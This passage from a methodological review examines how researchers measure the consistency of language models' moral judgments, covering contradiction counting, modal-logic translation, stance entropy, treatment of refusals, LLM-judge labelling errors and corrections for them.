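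In another experiment, the models ranked 19 fixed options, from a high-level visit to Taiwan to a full nuclear attack. The researchers compared the rankings using a rescaled Kendall's τ, which equals the share of option pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. GPT-4 was now among the most consistent models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent. One explanation is that GPT-4 had fairly stable priorities but varied in which measures it mentioned. The ranking task also differs in that it includes options so extreme that any model is likely to put them last.

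The study's figures also qualify its claim that rewording a prompt can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. Rewordings that kept the meaning caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and clearly less than sampling at 1. Only larger changes, such as a different pair of countries or a different role for the model, caused as much inconsistency as sampling at about 0.6 to 0.8 for most models.

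### Counting contradictions

The opposite approach counts only contradictions, but NLI classifiers are poor at detecting them in open-ended text. In *RECOM*, the classifier labeled 23.9% of randomly mismatched pairs as contradictions. The rate on real pairs was 10 to 12 percentage points higher for two models, but no higher for two others. Twenty compatible answers form 190 pairs, so a false alarm rate of 23.9% would produce about 45 apparent contradictions.

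Nokhiz and colleagues instead translate answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary (□), possible (◇), obligatory (○), permitted (P) and forbidden (F). One of their scenarios concerns a mother with late-stage dementia who wakes every morning asking for her husband. He died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that such a lie "may be viewed as a compassionate act" but also raises concerns about manipulating a vulnerable person. The translation is

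L → (◇A ∧ □R)

where L means that the child lies, A that the act is compassionate, and R that it raises those concerns. In words, if the child lies, the lie is possibly compassionate and necessarily raises concerns.

Human annotators and software agents based on Google's Gemini models produced the translations together. The researchers then compared the statements from each pair of answers. The other two models were GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B. Each model received three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three framings (duty, consequences and virtue).

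### What the 78% rate counts

Three prompts produce three answers and therefore only three pairs. The rate of 78% pools the three models' answers to the duty-based prompts about the mother, so it means 7 of 9 pairs. Over the whole study, the rate was much lower:

| Framing | Conflicting pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 9 of 36 | 0.25 |
| Consequences | 7 of 36 | 0.19 |
| Virtue | 3 of 36 | 0.08 |
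| All | 19 of 108 | 0.18 |

These shares come from adding up the individual results. The paper's own averages for consequences and virtue, 0.22 and about 0.14, do not match those results. The pairs also overlap, so a single answer that conflicts with the other two makes 2 of 3 pairs conflict.

None of the seven conflicting pairs about the mother contains opposite advice. Llama accounts for three of them, although all its answers mainly say that the matter depends on several things. In the first answer, it depends on motivations and consequences. In the second, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long term. The translations are

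M ↔ C

M ↔ ○(W ∧ T)

where M means that the choice is morally correct, C that someone considers motivations and consequences, W that someone weighs honesty against harm, and T that someone considers the long term. Together they imply C ↔ ○(W ∧ T). Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because it equates a fact with an obligation. But two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, and these can. M and C could be true while the obligation also holds. The translation also turned "depends on" into "if and only if", which is a much stronger claim. A decision can depend on motives, consequences and the mother's needs all at once.

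GPT-OSS accounts for two more conflicts. All three of its answers defend the lie or criticise rigid truth-telling, but they disagree about whether Kantian duty-based ethics always forbids lying. This is a real difference in a premise, but not in the advice. Mistral's two conflicts are about how absolute the duty to tell the truth is, and none of its answers reaches a verdict.

The method can also miss opposite advice. In another scenario, the manager of a library system must choose between expanding busy branches and spreading money evenly over smaller ones. With the duty-based prompts, Llama favored expanding the busy branches in its first and third answers but an even spread in its second. The published count for these answers is 0, perhaps because the formulas represent each policy as "justifiable", and two rival policies can both be justifiable.

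In a third scenario, a company's rules require the dismissal of an employee who has shown remorse. With the consequence-based prompts, GPT-OSS accepted an exception in one answer, preferred support or progressive discipline in another, and favoured dismissal in the last. Here the count matches the advice:

| Model, scenario and framing | Counted conflicts | Pairs with opposite advice |
|---|---|---|
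| Llama, mother, duty | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama, library, duty | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS, employee, consequences | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A program could check the logic more strictly. For a different purpose, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a language model write the competing duties in a dilemma as constraints for Z3, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true, whereas Nokhiz and colleagues argue for each conflict in prose. A solver that treated the obligation in Llama's second statement as a single claim would classify the two statements as compatible. But it could detect the reversal about the library only if both answers used the same symbol for the same policy and the translation recorded which policy each answer preferred. In the published translations, each answer has its own list of symbols, and the researchers sometimes have to assume that two symbols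 mean the same thing. Translating answers into logic therefore still requires deciding when two phrases are equivalent, which is the problem clustering was meant to solve.

### Whether the prompts ask the same question

A contradiction shows inconsistency only if the two prompts call for the same judgment. Nokhiz and colleagues state that their prompts "differ only in surface-level phrasing", but two of the duty-based prompts about the mother concern different acts. One describes the lie as a violation of a universal duty and asks, "Is this morally correct?" The other asks the same question about telling the truth, which it describes as rigid adherence to a rule. A consistent model could therefore answer yes to one and no to the other. The logical translation handles this better than comparing yes-or-no answers would, because it records which act each statement is about.

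The prompts also contain different arguments, and some add facts. One consequence-based prompt about the library states that funding rural branches creates a "massive surge in marginal utility" that outweighs the convenience of city users. Another states that an even distribution would reduce total library use across the city. Someone who judges policies only by their consequences should consider this information and may reach a different verdict because of it. The study counts Llama's answers to these two prompts as a contradiction, but that classification depends on the translation, which turned "morally justifiable" and "morally correct" into an obligation.

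The reversal about the employee is open to the same objection. GPT-OSS accepted an exception after a prompt stating that dismissal would ruin the employee's family financially, but favoured dismissal after a prompt containing a warning about a breakdown in discipline. It may have weighed this information or simply followed whichever argument it was given. Including both arguments in every prompt, and changing only their order and wording, would help to separate these explanations. The study also reports only one answer per prompt, so it cannot show how much the answers would have varied with the same prompt.

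### Different but compatible considerations

Suppose a model answers the question about the cheating partner in these two ways:

- Tell your friend, who has a right to know, and choose a private moment.
- Tell your friend, because finding out later would hurt more, and offer them a place to stay.

Neither answer implies the other, so the strict and relaxed rules both put them in different clusters. BERTScore would probably also rate them as fairly different, because they share few words beyond the verdict. A correct count of contradictions would be zero, since the friend's adviser could do everything recommended in both answers.

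The table compares the two approaches on sets of five answers, assuming that every judgment about a pair is correct.

| Five answers | Pairs that are not equivalent | Pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|
| All say "tell", each with a different reason | 1 | 0 |
| Three say "tell" and two "do not tell", each with a different reason | 1 | 0.6 |
| Three say "tell" and two "do not tell", with no reasons | 0.6 | 0.6 |
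| Five different evasions | 1 | 0 |

Counting non-equivalent pairs of answers gives the same score to a model that always recommends telling the friend and to one that sometimes recommends against it. Counting contradictions separates those two models, but it gives a perfect score to a model that never recommends either choice.

Counting contradictions still requires deciding whether a conditional answer conflicts with an unconditional one. The six answers about the cheating partner form 15 pairs, and no two of the full answers are equivalent. If only opposite verdicts conflict, answer 6 contradicts each of the others, which gives 5 contradictory pairs, 10 compatible ones and a contradiction rate of 0.33. If "tell" also conflicts with "tell only if you are certain", there are 11 contradictory pairs and 4 compatible ones, and the rate is 0.73.

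Researchers can report separate shares for pairs of answers that are equivalent, different but compatible, and contradictory, which avoids forcing the compatible pairs into either of the other groups. The middle share is worth reporting because omissions can affect what a person does. If only half of a model's answers include a warning that a false accusation could end a relationship, the answers may never contradict one another, but some users will act without having seen the warning.

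## Sorting answers into fixed stances, and the errors this brings

The methods so far compare a model's answers with one another, whereas stance extraction fixes the groups in advance. The researcher writes a short list of stances, such as "tell", "do not tell" and "no clear answer", and a program or a person assigns each answer to one of them. Answers that give the same advice for different reasons share a group, however long they are. But putting an answer in the wrong group changes the entropy as much as a real change in stance does.

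### MoralChoice and marginal action entropy

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, used fixed stances to survey 28 language models. Their dataset, MoralChoice, contains 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither of two actions is clearly better, and 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better. The paper gives the total as 1,767, but these two figures add up to 1,367. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can either assist or refuse.

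Each model received every scenario in six forms. One question style asked for the letter A or B, another asked the model to repeat its preferred option word for word, and another asked whether it preferred the first action to the second, yes or no. Each style appeared with the actions in both orders. Scherrer and colleagues drew ten answers per form for high-ambiguity scenarios and five for low-ambiguity ones, at a temperature of 1. A program then matched each answer to an action:

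1. It looked for exactly the answer that the question had asked for.
2. If that failed, it looked for common variations that the researchers had seen in early tests.
3. If that failed too, it reduced the words to their stems, so that "telling" counts as "tell", and compared again.

The score is the entropy of the two actions after averaging over the question forms:

p(a | z) = answers matched to action a under form z / valid answers under form z

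p(a) = average of p(a | z) over the six forms

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Scherrer and colleagues call H the marginal action entropy. For a single question form, they describe it as a kind of semantic entropy, with the actions as the clusters.

Swapping the order of the options can expose an inconsistency that is not visible in the text of the answers. Suppose a model always replies "A". Its answers are identical strings, so their entropy is 0. But "A" means "tell" in one order and "do not tell" in the other, so the marginal action entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two actions. An entailment classifier could detect the inconsistency only if it received the question and its options along with each answer.

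Scherrer and colleagues also report the average entropy within each form and a measure of how far the forms differ from one another. When the forms have equal weights, the two add up to the marginal action entropy. Azizi's calculation makes the same kind of split, between the effect of rewording and that of random sampling. For the model that always replies "A", all of the 0.69 comes from differences between forms. Three small OpenAI models came close to this pattern in the low-ambiguity scenarios. They were fairly certain within each form but changed their choice with the order of the options or the style of the question.

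In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven had clear preferences. Those seven had an average marginal action entropy of 0.7, which Scherrer and colleagues interpret as a split of about 80/20. That is correct only with base-2 logarithms, which give 0.72 for such a split. With natural logarithms, an 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.50, and 0.7 would mean the models were choosing at random.

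### Refusals and unmatched answers

The MoralChoice prompts included an instruction not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot", but some models refused anyway. Scherrer and colleagues excluded refusals and other invalid answers from the calculation. If a model gave no valid answer to a question form, they set the probability of each action to 0.5. A model that always refuses therefore gets the same entropy as one that chooses at random. If it answers just once in ten tries and refuses the rest, it gets a perfect score for consistency.

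Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models moral and opinion questions and required a clear stance in at most 50 words. They counted refusals as a third category alongside the two stances, so the maximum entropy is ln 3 = 1.10. The table compares the two treatments of refusals for ten answers to one question form.

| Ten answers | Refusals excluded | Refusals as a third category |
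|---|---|---|
| 10 refusals | 0.69 | 0 |
| 9 refusals, 1 "tell" | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 refusals, 5 "tell" | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 refusals, 4 "tell", 4 "do not tell" | 0.69 | 1.05 |

Counting refusals as a third category suits a study of what users experience, because a user who sometimes gets advice and sometimes a refusal is being treated inconsistently. Excluding refusals suits a study of how stable a model's verdicts are when it gives them, but the study should then report the refusal rate and not replace missing answers with 0.5.

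The four models in Carro and colleagues' study were very consistent when they answered the same prompt six times. Average entropy ranged from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for OpenAI's o3. The smallest possible value above 0 for six answers is 0.45, from a 5-1 split, so at most about 2% to 5% of questions produced any disagreement, depending on the model. The highest value for a single question was 1.0114, from o3, which is the entropy of a 3-2-1 split like the one in the running example about the cheating partner.

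Carro and colleagues did not average their score over different question forms, although they call it marginal action entropy. Rewording a question had a much larger effect than repeating it. They discarded 155 of their 300 questions because at least one of the four models changed its stance when the question was paraphrased. Even if no two models changed on the same question, the average model must have changed its stance on about 13% of the 300 questions.

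Researchers can also ask again after an invalid answer, as in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025). Many apparent refusals in that study were answers in the wrong format, and many models gave a valid answer within two attempts. But repeating the question until a model gives a valid answer has the same drawback as excluding refusals, because a model that usually refuses is recorded as holding a verdict it rarely gives.

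Formatting failures also vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that matching rules failed to find an answer in 25.2% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and in 1.1% of replies from a Falcon 3 model of similar size. If a moral consistency test excludes such failures, it scores some models on nearly all their answers and others on only some of theirs. Conditional advice is probably harder to match than a plain "yes", so the excluded answers may be the ones that differ most from the rest.

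### Sorting open-ended answers with an LLM judge

Matching rules work poorly on whole paragraphs, so researchers usually have an LLM judge assign each paragraph to an answer from a fixed list, rather than form open clusters. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) built ValueConsistency, a dataset of more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving. For the open-ended test, they asked each model for a paragraph of arguments about a question. Llama 3 then decided which of the possible answers the paragraph leaned towards, and each answer counted as supporting or opposing the topic.

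Most models were somewhat less consistent in these paragraphs than on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Across related questions on one topic, multiple choice made the Yi model 27% more consistent and a Japanese model from Stability AI 57% more consistent. Llama 2, however, was 20% less consistent with multiple choice. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) had earlier found larger problems. According to Moore and colleagues, it showed that a few models were fairly inconsistent between paraphrases and between the two formats.

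The gap between formats could arise even if a model's views are equally stable in both. A model asked for arguments is encouraged to cover both sides, while in multiple choice it has to pick one. Moore and colleagues mostly allowed only "supports" and "opposes", so Llama 3 had to assign even a balanced paragraph to one side, and a slight change in emphasis could reverse the label. Any labelling mistakes by Llama 3 would also affect only the open-ended results.

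### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

To check Llama 3's labels, Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus label the same paragraphs. The median Fleiss's kappa among the three was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two stances are equally common and each judge is right with probability a, independently of the others, the expected kappa is

κ = (2a − 1)²

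A kappa of 0.7 would then mean that each judge is right about 92% of the time. But language models learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes, in which case their accuracy can be much lower. Suppose 80 of 100 paragraphs take a clear side and 20 are balanced. If three judges all label the clear ones correctly but call every balanced one "supports", they agree perfectly and kappa is 1, even though 20% of their labels are wrong. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may all fail to recognise certain features of a text.

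There is evidence of such a shared blind spot in moral answers. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), two trained people sorted 198 answers to moral dilemmas into five classes: supports the action, opposes it, considers it permissible but not required, is uncertain or says it depends, and refuses or is invalid. GPT-4o mini matched the final human labels in 81% of cases. It did well on clear support and opposition but never used the classes for hedges and refusals, so it mislabelled all 12 hedges and 11 refusals, which made up 23 of its roughly 37 errors. GPT-5 mini, a newer model, reduced the five classes to two. In a study without human coders, agreement between these two models could have looked reassuring.

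### Measured error rates

Sorting errors are rare when a model chooses from listed options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked matching rules on tests of sexism, racism and morality. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) did the same for tests of stereotyping and found three errors in 200 answers. In all three, a program that looked for overlapping text had picked the wrong option.

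Open-ended answers are harder to sort into fixed stances. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students each rated 100 answers on a scale from 1 ("strongly reject") to 5 ("strongly endorse").

| Study | Type of answer | Labelling method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* | Printed options | Matching rules | At least 98% |
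| *Redirected, Not Removed* | Printed options | Matching rules | 98.5% |
| Elkins and Chun | Decision and reasoning, five classes | GPT-4o mini | 81% |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Open-ended, five-point scale | GPT-4.1 | 80% and 62% |

The 80% and 62% in the last row are for the two students separately. The students' ratings matched each other only 56% of the time, so much of the judge's apparent error reflects uncertainty about what an answer means. The judge was within one point of each student on at least 97% of the answers, and the students were within one point of each other on 95%.

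People can agree much more closely. *IssueBench* (2025), a study of political bias in writing assistance, had two of its authors label 500 texts, and they disagreed on only 14. It also used a five-point scale, with a separate class for refusals, and defined the second and fourth points precisely, as texts that overwhelmingly favour one side but briefly mention the other. Its texts may also have taken clearer sides. The best test of a stance list is therefore whether people can apply it to answers from the study that will use it.

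A low overall error rate can also hide frequent errors on difficult answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), language models judged whether answers were accurate, and were right 96% to 97% of the time overall. On ambiguous answers, they were right only 62% to 66% of the time, depending on the prompt. The models were not judging moral stance, but moral dilemmas are likely to produce many more ambiguous answers than factual questions do.

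### Hedges and conditions

A list with only "tell" and "do not tell" has no place for "tell only if you are certain", so a judge must treat the condition either as a minor detail or as a reason not to act. In the running example, answers 1 to 3 say "tell", answer 6 says "do not tell", and the result depends on how the judge labels answers 4 and 5, which both require certainty or proof.

| Label for answer 4 | Label for answer 5 | Split | Entropy |
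|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | Tell | 5-1 | 0.45 |
| Do not tell | Tell | 4-2 | 0.64 |
| Do not tell | Do not tell | 3-3 | 0.69 |
| Depends | Tell | 4-1-1 | 0.87 |
| Depends | Depends | 3-2-1 | 1.01 |

The second row shows a plausible mistake. Answer 4 reads "Only if you are certain. A false accusation could wreck a good relationship", and most of it is an argument against telling. Answer 5 ends with a recommendation to tell.

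Adding a "depends" class avoids forcing a choice, but the class can group answers that have little in common. "Only if you are certain", "only if your friend has asked to know" and "it depends on your values" would all count as the same stance. A model that gave a different one of these answers each time would get an entropy of 0. Conditional verdicts and answers without a verdict therefore need separate classes, as they do in a clustering prompt. If the conditions matter, the judge also has to record and compare them.

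Judges can turn hedges into verdicts, but they can also mistake answers for abstentions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and a person each judged whether 100 responses to unanswerable questions were abstentions. They disagreed on 16, and in 10 of these only the model labeled the response an abstention. The same model never used the abstention classes in Elkins and Chun's test, so a judge's bias in one task is a poor guide to its bias in another.

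### Negated questions

Some paraphrases reverse the question. "Yes" to "Should you tell your friend?" and "no" to "Should you keep quiet?" express the same advice. If half the paraphrases are reversed, a program that records only the yes or no would give a perfectly consistent model an entropy of 0.69, and would give a model that says yes to every question an entropy of 0, the score for perfect consistency.

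A researcher needs a key that records what each answer means for each question. For example, "yes" to supporting factory farming counts as opposing animal rights. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write this key and then checked it by hand. They had to swap the labels for 59 of 486 questions (12%) on controversial topics, compared with 6 of 371 on uncontroversial topics. Swapped labels don't change the entropy of repeated answers to a single question, because only the names of the two groups change, but they matter when a study pools questions for which "yes" expresses opposite stances.

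Even with a correct key, a forced yes-or-no answer can misrepresent a model's stance. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and with "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with the second statement as endorsing the robbery, although strictly it means only that the model does not rule out robbery.

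Across all the dilemmas, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time with the positive wording and 77% with the negative one. Another wording, such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", raised the rate to 100%. These models disagreed with most statements of either kind, which the key scored as a reversal of their moral views.

Human labelers confirmed only 63 of the 102 answers that the yes-or-no reading counted as endorsements. Of the rest, 25 opposed the action, 8 hedged, 5 were refusals or invalid, and 1 said the action was permissible but not required. Across all 16 models, the estimated share of real endorsements was 34% with the positive wording, 26% with the simple negation and 42% with the longer negation. The models' stances did change with the wording, but by much less than the raw figures for the small models suggest.

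Most of the false endorsements came from the longer wording, where 26 of 57 apparent endorsements were wrong, compared with none of 9 for the positive wording. An error rate that varies with the wording can make consistent answers look inconsistent. Suppose a model opposes the robbery every time, and a program labels all its answers correctly with the positive wording but mislabels 40% of them with a negative one. If the two wordings are equally common, 20% of the labels are wrong and the entropy is 0.50 instead of 0.

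### When the first word contradicts the reasoning

Elkins and Chun required each model to give its decision before its reasoning. In 13.1% of the answers that people labelled, the reasoning supported the opposite decision. The rate was 31.8% for the small open models, 4.5% for American commercial models and 3.0% for Chinese ones. A program that reads the decision and a person who reads the explanation would assign such an answer to opposite stances.

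Researchers had already seen a related problem in multiple-choice tests, where they often use the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token instead of having the model write its answer. Wang and colleagues reported in *"My Answer is C"* (2024) that these probabilities do not match the answers that instruction-trained models write. Moore and colleagues used first-token probabilities for their multiple-choice questions, but they checked that the models replied with the option letters and excluded several smaller models that could not.

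When an answer opens with one verdict and concludes with another, it is unclear which should count as its stance. The first word may be a guess that the model's later reasoning contradicts, but a hurried user may read only that word. A study can label the two verdicts separately and report how often they conflict. Asking for the reasoning first might reduce these conflicts, but it could also change the verdicts.

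### How labelling errors change the entropy

Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts with probability p, and each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the verdict. The share of answers that receive the first label is then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The table shows the effect of a 10% error rate.

| True split | True entropy | Split after errors | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 90/10 | 0.33 |
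| 90/10 | 0.33 | 82/18 | 0.47 |
| 80/20 | 0.50 | 74/26 | 0.57 |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 50/50 | 0.69 |

Random sorting errors raise entropy most for the most consistent models and don't change it for an evenly split model. They also make models look more alike. If 10% of answers are sorted wrongly, the entropy difference between a model that always says yes and one with an 80/20 split shrinks from 0.50 to 0.25 nats. With ten answers per question, a perfectly consistent model would then get a perfect score on only 35% of questions.

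A ranking can reverse if the judge makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose all of model C's answers are "tell", but they are long, qualified paragraphs, and the judge misclassifies 15% of them. Model D's answers are one plain sentence each, 90% of them are "tell", and the judge misclassifies 2% of its answers. Model C's measured entropy is 0.42 and model D's is 0.36, so the less consistent model scores better.

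Random errors also affect comparisons between two wordings. Even if a model's stance never changes, two labels that each have a 10% error rate will differ in 18% of pairs. In *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), open-weight models switched sides in a similar share of pairs, 16.9%, when the questions differed only in a politically loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Random errors cannot explain the whole result, however, because the answers moved by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side associated with the term, and random errors would not systematically favour that side.

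Systematic errors can lower the entropy instead. Suppose a model supports telling the friend in 50% of its answers, hedges in 30% and opposes telling in 20%. With three classes, the entropy is 1.03. A judge that reads every hedge as support produces an 80/20 split and an entropy of 0.50. If the model supported telling in half its answers and hedged in the other half, the same judge would put every answer in one class, and the entropy would be 0, the score for perfect consistency.

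Counting hedges as support can never raise the entropy if they would otherwise have their own class, because it only merges two classes. But it can raise the entropy if the study would otherwise have excluded hedges. A model that opposes telling in 70% of its answers and hedges in the rest would score 0 with the hedges excluded and 0.61 with them counted as support.

Entropy over fixed verdicts can still carry useful information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that dilemmas with higher entropy across repeated answers were more likely to get a different verdict when the story was altered. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so entropy can partly identify fragile verdicts but misses many of them.

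### Correcting the labels

If the error rate is known and the errors are random, the formula can be reversed:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

An observed share of 74% and an error rate of 10% give the true share of 80%. With few answers, the formula can produce impossible results, such as an estimated share of 112.5% when all ten labels are "tell".

Prediction-powered inference corrects systematic errors as well. People label a random sample of the answers, and the researcher uses the difference between the human labels and the judge's to adjust the judge's result for the full set. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used it to correct for errors an LLM made when extracting values from answers to reasoning problems. Elkins and Chun suggested it for moral stances but did not apply it.

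Suppose a judge labels 80% of 1,000 answers as support. In a random sample of 200 of those answers, the judge labels 82% as support and people label 70%. Subtracting this 12-point difference from the judge's 80% gives a corrected share of 68% for the full set. The correction raises the entropy of the pooled answers from 0.50 to 0.63.

This works well for shares pooled over many answers, but a moral consistency score usually averages the entropy of individual questions, and the pooled share cannot replace that average. If a model always supports the action on half the questions and always opposes it on the other half, the pooled entropy is 0.69 even though the entropy of every question is 0. To correct the average, a researcher needs people to label every answer to some of the questions, so that each of those questions has one entropy from the human labels and one from the judge's labels.

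### Stable verdicts in varied answers

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the May 2026 comparison mentioned earlier, had each model label its own verdict instead of using a separate judge. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each reply had to include a yes-or-no judgment, a confidence rating, an ethical framework from a list of six, and two or three sentences of reasoning. Only 1.2% of the calls failed or returned an unreadable reply.

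Each model kept its verdict on 9 or 10 of the 10 paraphrase pairs, with or without a setting that makes it reason before answering. Qwen3.5 scored 10 in both settings, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 9 in both. Claude and DeepSeek scored 10 without extra reasoning and 9 with it. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models, since a model that keeps its verdict on only 74% of all possible pairs would still score 10 out of 10 about one time in twenty.

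These results are compatible with much lower text-similarity scores, such as the highest SaGE score of 0.681 for answers. The SaGE experiments used older models, which may explain part of the difference. But the two measures would differ even on the same answers, because a new reason for the same verdict lowers text similarity and leaves verdict entropy at 0.

The 2026 comparison gives direct evidence that reasons can vary more than verdicts. Across three replies to the same scenario, the yes-or-no verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting, while the ethical framework varied on 4 to 22. Turning on extra reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios and the framework on 9% to 19%. For Claude, the figures were 1% and 9%. The models labelled their own frameworks, so the labels may not describe the reasoning accurately. Still, a measure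 that compares whole explanations would detect many such changes that a yes-or-no field misses.

A yes-or-no field can also miss changes in the advice. If a model calls an action a duty in one answer and merely acceptable in another, both answers to "Is it permissible?" are yes. Verdicts can therefore be highly consistent even when the advice users receive varies in firmness.
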